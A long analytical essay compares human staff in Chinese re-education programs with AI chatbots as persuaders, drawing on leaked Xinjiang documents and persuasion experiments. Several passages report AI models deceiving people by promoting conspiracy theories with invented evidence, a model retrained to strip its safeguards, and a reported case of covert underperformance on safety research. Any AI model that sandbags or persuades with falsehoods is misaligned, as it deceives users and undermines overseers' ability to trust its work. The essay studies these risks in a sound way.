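People who work in a re-education program can stop believing in it. They can pity a detainee, take a bribe, work slowly or tell someone outside what is going on. Chinese officials and police did all of these things, and some detainees went home as a result. But staff also beat detainees, and most followed orders.

### What the camp order forbade

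The authorities in Xinjiang worried about contact between staff and detainees. Their 2017 order banned private exchanges, which The Hindu describes as a ban on befriending inmates. The translation in ICIJ's *China Cables Telegram* (2019) is narrower. In it, staff must not give phones to detainees, because this could lead to staff "interacting with students" and to "collusion between inside and outside." The officials may have been worried about friendships, or about guards renting out their phones. Either would help a detainee reach his family. The officials presumably banned it because they thought it might happen, but the ban isn't evidence of how often it did.

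Other parts of the order left staff as little discretion as possible. The anthropologist Darren Byler, in *A Xinjiang scholar’s close reading of the China Cables*, notes that camps had to pick "politically strong" staff and replace weaker ones. Teachers had to keep to a central curriculum, and the order favored video lectures shown on monitors. Radio Free Asia's *Newly Leaked Official Chinese Documents Include Operating Manual For Xinjiang Internment Camps* quotes a rule against bringing phones or cameras into teaching areas.

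A recorded lecture can't befriend a detainee or answer his objections. A chatbot can answer his objections, but it can't lend him a phone, as a staff member could.

### Officials who relented

The best-documented case of an official who relented is Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand, a county of about 900,000 people, nearly all of them Uyghur. *‘Absolutely No Mercy’* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019) describes his downfall using internal party documents leaked to the *New York Times*. Wang built two large detention facilities and put 20,000 people in them. Then, without permission, he ordered the release of more than 7,000 inmates. The party stripped him of power, prosecuted him, and made officials across Xinjiang listen to a reading of his confession.

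In the confession, Wang said he had feared that detaining so many people would deepen resentment and set off violence. He also wanted a promotion and had poverty targets that looked impossible to meet with so many working-age people in the camps. He may have confessed under duress, so the party could have invented the selfish motives. Investigators also accused him of forcing 1,500 families into unheated apartments in midwinter. The releases mattered whether or not he was kind. Thousands of people got out because the man in charge thought his orders were bad for his county and perhaps for his career.

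Wang ran the county, so replacing the camps' teachers with a chatbot would have left him in his post. But if the state had used software to try to change people's beliefs in their homes, Yarkand would have kept its workers, and Wang would have lost one of his main reasons to object.

Other officials resisted too. The party jailed Gu Wensheng, the leader of another southern county, for trying to slow the detentions and shield Uyghur officials. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang over the "fight against separatism", more than 20 times as many as the year before. The number suggests a lot of reluctance but is a poor measure of it, because the party treated any expression of doubt as a crime during this campaign. Many of those it investigated may never have helped anyone.

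Some gaps between orders and detentions also had causes other than mercy. In one week of June 2017, the police data system flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang, and police sent 15,683 of them to camps. ICIJ reports that officials explained the difference by saying that police could not find some of the people and that others had died while someone else went on using their identity cards.

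Police also relented in the campaign against Falun Gong. *Falun Gong* (Cook, 2017), a report for the American organization Freedom House, describes how practitioners and their families spent more than a decade phoning and visiting police and judges to ask them not to take part. By the mid-2010s, some police were letting practitioners meditate in custody, releasing them after a few days or declining to arrest them. In 2015 a judge in Shaanxi province exempted a practitioner from punishment, the first known verdict of its kind.

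Cook concludes that the outreach had some effect, but she also lists other causes. The government had purged the security chief Zhou Yongkang and the head of the 6-10 Office, the agency that led the campaign, and had abolished the labor camps. These causes are hard to separate from the outreach, because the callers cited the purges. One caller would remind officers that the top of the 6-10 Office had fallen and ask what future they expected. Some police may therefore have relented out of fear for their own future.

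The evidence for the outreach comes largely from interviews with practitioners and their lawyers, who would want to believe that it worked. Even if it did, the relief was patchy. Freedom House verified 933 prison sentences given to practitioners between January 2013 and June 2016.

Still, people under pressure had changed the minds of some of those applying it. A police officer who changed his mind could keep looking the other way. A detainee might also argue a chatbot out of its position, but the next conversation would normally start from the operator's instructions again.

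Corruption helped some practitioners and hurt others. Families could sometimes bribe police to free a relative, which software would not allow. But the prospect of bribes also gives police a reason to make arrests. Police also charged families "fees" for the food and lodging of people they had taken away, and stole cash and computers during raids.

### Leaks and hacks

The 2017 order became public because someone inside leaked it. Abdulahad (2022) describes the leak in *Witness Statement*. She is a Uyghur living in the Netherlands who testified to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. She says "a source inside" passed the file to someone abroad, who tried other people without success before sending it to her in June 2019. She posted one page on Twitter to see what would happen. Two researchers contacted her, and the documents eventually reached ICIJ.

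She then received a message threatening to leave her body in the trash bin at her door. Chinese state security agents met her former husband in Dubai, drove him into the desert and told him that nobody would find his body there for decades. They also gave him a USB stick that would have let them monitor her computer.

The *New York Times* documents came from a member of the Chinese political establishment, who hoped that publishing them would stop party leaders, including Xi Jinping, from escaping blame. The motives of Abdulahad's original source are unknown.

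The Xinjiang Police Files, which include mug shots of more than 2,800 detainees, came from a hacker, so their release didn't depend on an insider objecting. An operator that replaces staff with software removes potential leakers but still has files that a hacker can steal. It would have more files, since a chatbot can produce a transcript of every conversation.

Replacing staff with software could make leaks much less likely, because a leak takes only one person and software needs far fewer people. Suppose each of the 33,300 workers in the earlier example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.9999^33,300, or about 96%. If 30 engineers with the same individual chance of leaking run the software instead, the figure is about 0.3%. Real workers do not act independently, since one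 harsh punishment can frighten all of them, and each engineer would have access to much more information than a single teacher. Even so, the engineers would need to be far more willing to leak than the teachers to make up for their small number.

This calculation overstates what AI would have changed in Xinjiang. The people who leaked the documents had access to secret orders and leaders' speeches, so they were probably not the classroom teachers a chatbot would have replaced.

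Some teachers later became witnesses. Police had forced Sayragul Sauytbay, a kindergarten administrator and party member, to teach Mandarin in a camp. She later received asylum in Sweden and described torture in the camp. A former employee of Xinjiang's television station, who taught Mandarin during a month in detention, talked to the Associated Press after he reached Europe. If chatbots had taught the classes, there would have been fewer witnesses like these, but there would still have been the other detainees, who gave much of the testimony.

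It is less clear that the leaks protected anyone. The Chinese government called the documents fabricated. Some camps had already lost their guard towers and fences when the order leaked, possibly in response to foreign critics, who had been describing the camps for about two years by then.

### Cruelty and obedience

Human staff also inflicted the worst treatment. In WHYY's *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work*, an Associated Press report, the television employee said that police lined the detainees up twice a day and questioned a few of them in Mandarin. Those who could not answer were beaten or went without food for days. Once an officer asked an old farmer whether he liked the detention center. The farmer apologized in a mix of broken Mandarin and Uyghur for not understanding, and the officer hit him on the head with a baton. Other former detainees told ICIJ's reporters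 and partners about electric batons, water torture and rape.

The order did little to restrain this. Byler points out that the order forbade attacks on staff but set no limits on the force that staff could use, apart from keeping guns out of the detainees' area and telling staff to prevent "abnormal deaths." Staff also seem to have ignored some rules that would have helped detainees. The order called for detainees to speak with relatives by phone at least once a week, but former detainees' accounts suggest that this often did not happen. It also set a minimum stay of one year, but some detainees say they got out sooner. Staff discretion could help or harm detainees, and nobody has measured which was more common.

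Living among Uyghurs did not reliably produce sympathy for them either. Zhu Hailun, the security chief who approved the order, grew up among Uyghurs and spoke their language like a native. Based on his interviews with Han Chinese people in Xinjiang, Byler would have expected someone with this background to feel some sympathy, but he found none in the order.

Sometimes the authorities' incentives encouraged cruelty. Cook reports that officers who "transformed" Falun Gong practitioners received bonuses and promotions. In Shandong province, the party secretary fined lower officials whenever a practitioner from their area went to Beijing to petition the government. The journalist Ian Johnson traced many deaths in custody there in 1999 and 2000 to these fines, which gave officials a reason to torture practitioners to keep them from going.

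A chatbot cannot hit anyone, and bonuses give it no incentive to. Detainees would gain if it replaced an officer who hit them, but they would gain less if it replaced only the teacher and the guards stayed.

Everything a chatbot says can also be saved and examined, whereas nobody can now check what a cellmate told a prisoner in Beijing in 1952. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used another AI to check 95,707 statements from three of their experiments. They also posted their participants' conversations online, which let outsiders examine their work more closely than any re-education program ever has.

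Those researchers wanted people to see the conversations. In Xinjiang, the order required cameras in every dormitory and classroom, with no blind spots, and guards watched the footage. The recordings helped the guards control the detainees, but a second rule forbade making important data public. Transcripts held only by the operator would also be a poor substitute for a witness. They could make things worse for a detainee, since they would preserve everything he admitted to believing.

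### Will a model argue for something it would otherwise rebut?

A teacher who thinks the official doctrine is nonsense may teach it badly. Experiments by Costello and colleagues tested whether AI models behave similarly. The experiments had 3,996 American participants, who each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. A later fact-check classified 91% of the participants' claims as false.

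In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. It lowered belief by 12.1 points on average when told to debunk the theory and raised it by 13.6 when told to promote it, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of participants after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o had almost the same effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, so its safeguards made hardly any difference.

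For the third experiment, the researchers added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6, partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations. Often it started to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it did argue for the theory, it persuaded people less than before.

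That is a large effect for such a simple instruction, but the operator has to be willing to give it. The instruction also did not stop the model from misleading people by picking true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

The fourth experiment compared models from four companies. The researchers used the companies' normal safeguards but gave the models permission to invent evidence. These were the results when the instruction was to promote the theory:

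| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims among those supporting its assigned side | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Costello and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 "almost entirely refused", but it argued for the theory in about a fifth of its conversations and refused outright in only 15.6%. In most of the others it argued against the theory, so the people it was meant to convince came away more doubtful. It behaved more like a camp teacher who contradicts the lesson than one who refuses to teach. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently, but GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction.

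Participants struggled to tell good arguments from bad. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting chatbot as more informative and less adversarial than the debunking one, and its arguments as stronger. A second AI conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the damage, lowering their belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. In a real program, someone would have to admit that the claims were false before such a correction could happen.

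GPT-5.2's resistance would protect people only from some kinds of correction, because it resisted arguing for claims that were mostly false, not persuasion in general. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiments, for instance, never refused. Re-education also tends to concern religion and politics, where an operator can make its case without stating many checkable falsehoods. An accuracy rule would not stop a chatbot from telling a Falun Gong practitioner, accurately, that her meditation puts her job at risk and frightens her children.

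### Refusal by the developer

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and employees. They worry that replacing these people with AI could remove an important check, and they want Claude's refusals to play a similar role. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes their comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. They want Claude to refuse in the same way "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

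It is uncertain whether this would cover re-education. A government that wants to correct a minority's religion usually holds power already and may not be trying to seize more. A commentary published by the University of Oxford notes that the constitution never explicitly mentions human rights and does not clearly integrate freedom of religion. But Askell and colleagues ask Claude to judge legitimacy by whether power is subject to fair process, accountability and openness. Secret camps that hold people without trial would fail all three tests. A publicly announced program run by an elected government might pass, even if some of the people in it did not want to be there.

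A written principle also does not guarantee behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of compliance in the conspiracy experiment, which shows that operators can get a good deal of deception from a model even when its developer cares about the problem. It does not show that Claude would break the rule about power, because misleading one volunteer in a study is very different from helping with a power grab.

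If a model did refuse reliably, however, it would in one respect protect people better than human conscience did. If 5% of the 33,300 workers refuse, the program can carry on with the other 95% or hire replacements. The party could likewise jail Wang and put a more obedient man in his office. A model that refuses does so in every conversation, and no guard can frighten it by punishing a colleague.

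But the operator can find out beforehand whether a model will refuse. It can run thousands of trial conversations, try different wordings and pick a model that complies. Three of the four models in the conspiracy experiment would have been suitable. The operator can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. Officials in Xinjiang had no such test for their staff. Wang had seemed like a safe appointment, and before he released any inmates he lined up party members at a rally and told them to wipe out terrorists. The party had to send secret teams of investigators across the region to find people like him, and he had already released the inmates by the time it found him.

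The developer's refusal is also a single decision, which the company may reverse under government pressure or because it changes its mind. When the company changes the model, the refusal can disappear from every conversation at once. To overcome refusals by human workers, an operator has to persuade, threaten or replace them one at a time, and can't be sure that those who give in will do the job properly.

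Human staff had quieter options than refusal, such as losing a file or working slowly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Developers have good reasons to remove this behavior, because nobody can rely on a system that secretly does its job badly. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to object openly and decline to take part, but not to sabotage the work or secretly hold back effort. For now, they also want it to rule out unauthorized reporting of wrongdoing to outsiders, because they do not think its judgment is good enough.

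That is a sensible rule for a system that talks to millions of people and sometimes misunderstands what it sees. It also means that a Claude model in Wang's position could have refused to run the camps, but could not have pretended to comply while quietly letting people out, or sent the order to Abdulahad.

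## Does AI tailor its arguments better than human re-educators did?

Thought reform was already highly personal. Prisoners and students had to write out their life histories, and officials and cellmates searched these accounts for faults and answered each person's doubts individually. AI can do some of this with a tiny fraction of the human time. It can also draw on detailed information about almost any subject a person might bring up, which cellmates could not.

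### Confession and autobiography

Lifton describes the procedure most fully in the case of a foreign doctor in Shanghai, whom he calls Dr. Vincent. Vincent was detained for three and a half years. He shared a small cell with eight Chinese prisoners who were advanced in their own reform and hoped to earn their release by reforming others. They sat him in the middle of the floor, formed a circle around him and shouted that he was a spy. At night an interrogator demanded that he confess.

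Vincent first invented an American spy ring, hoping that a big confession would get him better treatment, but he couldn't sustain the story when the interrogator pressed him for details. On the third night he began to recount every conversation he could remember with friends and associates from twenty years in China. By day he dictated the same material to another prisoner. His cellmates wrote down what he said and did, even his expressions, and the cell chief reported on him daily to prison officials, who sent back instructions.

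Vincent's captors then reinterpreted what he had told them. He had once mentioned to an American journalist, a friend and patient, that he had seen the Communist army's horse-drawn artillery. The interrogator said that the journalist was a spy and that Vincent had therefore supplied military intelligence. Telling someone else the price of shoes was treated as supplying economic intelligence. Vincent rewrote the whole confession many times. Three times he objected that he had not done something, and his captors put him back in chains for two or three days.

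Later Vincent joined the cell's study sessions, which took up 10 to 16 hours a day. Each prisoner had to voice his "wrong thoughts" so that the others could correct them. Vincent wondered, for example, why the Chinese had not confiscated all capitalist property as the Soviets had. A cellmate explained that foreign imperialists had held back China's capitalists, who could now reform and be useful to the state. If Vincent said he did not understand, his cellmates had to bring new facts. He could also call an inspector, but he told Lifton that he would just accept the answer, since refusing might set off another round of shouting.

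This exchange has the same basic form as a debunking dialogue, but Vincent's cellmates could punish him for disagreeing, and they had only Communist newspapers, books and pamphlets to read.

Students went through a similar process outside prison. Time magazine described how they talked about their grandparents, parents, siblings and friends while a party observer took notes. The last step was a "thought compendium", a self-analysis that could run to 50,000 words.

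The party seems to have developed these methods by trial and error. The CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion*, a review of Schein's book, finds no convincing evidence that officials derived them from a theory. The methods also took a great deal of time. In a single day of Vincent's study sessions, eight cellmates each spent 12 hours in the room, a total of 96 hours, although they were also working on their own reform.

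### Fitting a message to a person's traits

Tailoring can mean adjusting a message to someone's age, religion or politics, or answering the reasons they give for a belief. Much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns the first kind, but the evidence that it makes messages more persuasive is fairly weak.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the position each person started with. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had written using their age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home city, party and ideology. Most versions moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither the customized message nor a six-turn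 conversation did better than the generic message.

The experiments could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1.5 points, which is a large share of an effect this size. A much larger study from the same year could. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They personalized the conversations in three ways:

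- They gave the model the person's initial rating of the issue and written explanation of it.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, or about 5%. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

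The personal information included people's own explanations of their views, so this study did not test traits alone. The comparison is also less stark than it looks, because participants without personalization could still bring up their reasons in conversation and the AI could answer them. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the AI gained from being given personal information about someone, beyond what that person told it during the chat.

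On British policy issues, then, personal details did very little to make the AI more persuasive. But the AI had few details compared with a 50,000-word self-analysis, or with what a general assistant might learn about someone over years of use. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain background information might make more difference, and they cite other experiments in which AI customization did help. Neither study tested anything like the knowledge that Vincent's captors had of him.

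Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts mattered much more than tailoring. When they told the AI to focus on facts and evidence, it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on sympathetic listening, did worse than the plain instruction. The AI's claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to use information.

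The researchers also automated the kind of trial and error the party had used. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had it pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For two open models, this added 2.3 points to a base effect of 7.3, about five times what personalization added.

### Answering the reasons a person gives

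Research on debunking dialogues began with the hypothesis that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had done so little because they were not tailored to each believer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) argued that two people can believe the same theory on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal may miss what convinced either of them. A language model can draw on enough information to answer both people.

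Researchers asked 2,190 American believers to describe a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it. Most then spent about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their explanation and argued against it over three rounds. The rest talked to the AI about something unrelated. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed the theory than among the rest in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after two months, they found no significant rebound.

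*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, shows that people's reasons for believing such theories vary widely. The study was published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism. Among the 112 participants who discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that a plot is under way to replace white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person. For the other theories, the figure ranged from 31% to 53%. A leaflet could answer the common claims but would miss many of the others.

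The experiment's 1,224 participants each endorsed at least one antisemitic conspiracy theory. A dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated conversation did. Another group had the unrelated conversation and then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The message had little effect, and the dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more. Vincent's cellmates had likewise insisted that the government had "all the proof", but they could also keep him standing in chains until he agreed.

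After a little over a month, Rabb and colleagues still found about half of the dialogue's effect. They attribute most of the decline to falling belief in the comparison group, since belief in the dialogue group had risen by only about three points.

Neither study shows that tailoring produced the effect, because neither compared the tailored dialogue with an equally well-informed standard rebuttal. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closer to finding the cause by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. Their two experiments had 2,193 American participants, whose initial belief averaged about 81 out of 100.

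| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | Told the AI to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
| Intent disclosure | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
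| General statement | Left personal evidence out of the statement that participants rated | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 14.6 |
| Single message | Replaced the dialogue with one tailored reply | 11.8 |
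| Unrelated conversation | Had the AI discuss another topic | 1.4 |

Each version tested a possible explanation. If people had trusted the machine because it seemed neutral, disclosing the AI's intent should have weakened the effect. If a friendly tone had lowered their defenses, presenting the conversation as a debate should have weakened it. The inform-only version removed the instruction to persuade, and in practice the AI also did much less to build rapport. The short-reply version tested whether the AI was overwhelming people with text. Its replies had about half as many words as the standard ones, yet belief fell at least as much.

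Two other versions checked the measurement. One asked people to rate a general statement, to test whether they were only giving up a particular piece of evidence while still believing the theory. The other took the first rating before people wrote out their evidence, to test whether writing it out had distorted the starting score. Neither change made a clear difference.

Only the no-facts version clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking a person who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

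The other results are less precise than they look. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the total effect. Disclosing the AI's intent could therefore have reduced its influence by a third without the researchers detecting it. They are more confident in the weaker claim that every version except the no-facts one kept at least half the effect.

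The single message kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. So once a person has explained their reasons, an operator may not need much of a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, found that conversations were about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The results may differ because Hackenburg's participants needed the conversation to raise their objections, while those in *Just the Facts* had already written theirs down.

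All of these versions kept the tailoring. Even the single message answered the person's own reasons, and Costello and colleagues leave varying personalization separately to future work. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that most of the persuasion comes from facts, and that knowing a person's reasons helps the AI pick relevant facts. It is not known how much worse a good generic rebuttal would do.

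### Ignorance as a safeguard

Vincent's cellmates knew a great deal about him but probably much less about the world. They could explain the party's policy on capitalists because the party had an answer. GPT told someone who believed the moon landing was faked that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag, then went on to the evidence about the next person's theory. The cellmates could not have done this. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence.

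A corrector's ignorance could therefore protect a person's beliefs. Someone who knew more about a subject than the official correcting them could win the argument, at least privately. AI largely removes that advantage. But the advantage helped a Holocaust denier with an obscure argument as much as a prisoner who correctly insisted that he was not a spy, and the denier would often be better off without it.

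It is harder to tell whether accurate beliefs would survive. In the 2024 experiments, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's secret mind-control research. Costello and colleagues found that the AI did not significantly lower belief in these cases, but the estimate ranged from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so this is very weak evidence. The AI also argued mostly honestly, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true. An operator who wanted to talk people out of a true belief would have to use false or selective evidence, which models can also supply.

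The safeguard was also weak in custody. Like Jane Darrow, the Canadian teacher, Vincent began by repeating what his cellmates wanted to hear and gradually came to accept it. His cellmates did not need especially good evidence, because they could exploit his fear and exhaustion and talk to him all day. The mild appeals to empathy in the no-facts version are poor evidence of what that kind of pressure can do.

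Better evidence might make a change in belief last longer. Most of Lifton's Western subjects lost their new beliefs after they returned to families and newspapers that contradicted them. Participants in the 2024 study also returned to their ordinary lives, where they could look things up and talk to other believers, but the effect lasted at least two months. This may be due more to accurate evidence than to AI. A chatbot that misled people might lose its influence once they checked its claims.

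### Whom the experiments leave out

Participants in these studies were paid volunteers who could give honest reasons without risking punishment. Tailoring depends on that honesty, because if a detainee gives a false reason for his belief, the chatbot will rebut an argument that never convinced him. Vincent's captors tried to prevent such deception by accusing prisoners of resisting re-education if they went a week without confessing a wrong thought. An operator could make similar demands of people in custody, or look for their real reasons in old messages, but these experiments do not show whether either would work.

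Conspiracy theories are also unusually easy to challenge with evidence because they make claims about what happened. Many of the beliefs that re-education programs attack concern questions this kind of evidence can't settle, such as whether a Uyghur should pray or whether Tibet should be independent. Hackenburg and colleagues show that factual arguments can shift opinions on policy, where there may be no single correct answer, but few people hold their views on British policy proposals strongly enough to go to prison for them.

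The most committed believers are largely missing too. In the 2024 study, the AI lowered belief by 5.8 points among people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 11 points. Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracies overall. *Just the Facts* is somewhat more encouraging for someone trying to correct beliefs. In its second experiment, belief fell, relative to the comparison group, by 9.8 points among people who rated their theory as very important and by 14.7 points among the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance.

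Even the volunteers who called their belief important had only said so in a survey. A Falun Gong practitioner who has gone to a labor camp rather than sign a renunciation has shown much more commitment. Most of the volunteers also did not change sides. After the full dialogue with GPT-5.2, 23% of those who had leaned toward believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

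## Is a person easier to resist than an AI?

Most of the ways prisoners could resist thought reform relied on a human weakness. An interrogator might be ignorant, tired, self-interested or easy to fool. AI lacks some of these weaknesses, and in text conversations it now changes more minds than champion debaters do. But a chatbot can't surround someone with hostile cellmates, and some chatbots give in if a person keeps arguing.

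### How prisoners resisted, and what would still work

Prisoners could resist when they knew more than the person correcting them. The lecturer in Korea told American prisoners that very few Americans owned a car, which they knew was false. An AI gives people fewer such errors to catch, and they often miss the ones it makes. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was linked as closely to false claims as to true ones. These conversations were about British policy, though, and few people can check a policy statistic from memory. A prisoner has a better chance of noticing when his captors misdescribe his own life or religion.

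A prisoner could also question his correctors' motives. Dr. Vincent, a foreign doctor detained in Shanghai, had good reason to distrust his cellmates, who hoped to earn their own release by reforming him. A chatbot has no such personal stake, but its operator has motives, and a warning about bias does weaken a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other party.

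This warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. Among people who had strongly held the mistaken belief, 22% of those warned completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those not warned. People who read the warning also wrote more and argued more. So disputing motives still works against software, but the AI kept most of its influence despite a fairly heavy-handed warning. The researchers also had to prompt the suspicion themselves. A vaguer warning that AI systems can be biased had a significantly smaller effect, and an operator has little reason to give a more pointed one.

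People undergoing re-education could rarely outlast their persuaders, even when the persuaders were human. Vincent was alone against eight cellmates, and he gave in before they did. Software does not tire, and the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not seem to tire either, since they were no less effective late in a run of conversations. However, the experiments did not require them to continue all day.

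Staying silent was also hard in a cell, where Vincent's captors treated a week without a confession as resistance. A chatbot on its own can't punish anyone for saying nothing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could leave after the second exchange, and the conversation ended automatically after four minutes of inactivity. Silence would protect a detainee much less if the chatbot reported it to a guard.

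Peers could make it easier or harder to resist. During the Hundred Flowers campaign, students at Peking University could see from posters on the Democratic Wall that others shared their doubts. In prison, though, other inmates were usually part of the pressure, and Hans Barker, the Belgian bishop, kept his distance from them.

The absence of a hostile group may be the best reason to expect people to find a chatbot easier to resist, but they have no allies present either. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) use "closed loop" to mean a sustained private exchange with a chatbot in which nobody else is present to disagree. They are worried about chatbots that reinforce extremism, but a person whose beliefs a chatbot is being used to correct is just as alone with it, at least until he can talk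 to a friend.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tested directly whether people are easier to resist than AI. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI arguing for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

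The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders and motivate them. All the persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
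| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, returning | Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

The AI changed opinions by about 13 points on average. It was more persuasive than the humans on all ten issues, and the best human persuader, a coached debater, changed opinions by an estimated 9.9 points. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

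Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. This is the result most like conversion, but many of these people presumably started with only mild objections, so the same AI would probably convert far fewer committed believers.

In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Because participants were giving up money, it is harder to dismiss the other results as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear, although an extra 21 pence is a small sacrifice.

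One conversation with an AI is harder to resist than one with a person, but most of the effect fades in both cases. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The extra donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

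### Human speed as a limit

During coaching, the debaters could question the AI, reread their old conversations with a score for how far each one had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

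Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI to a debater's pace instead, with a wait of about 92 seconds before each reply and messages averaging 55 words. These limits reduced the AI's effect by about 30%, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of 1.7 points either way.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but they found the AI more human. They stayed for almost exactly as many exchanges as with the faster version, so the difference did not come from people leaving early.

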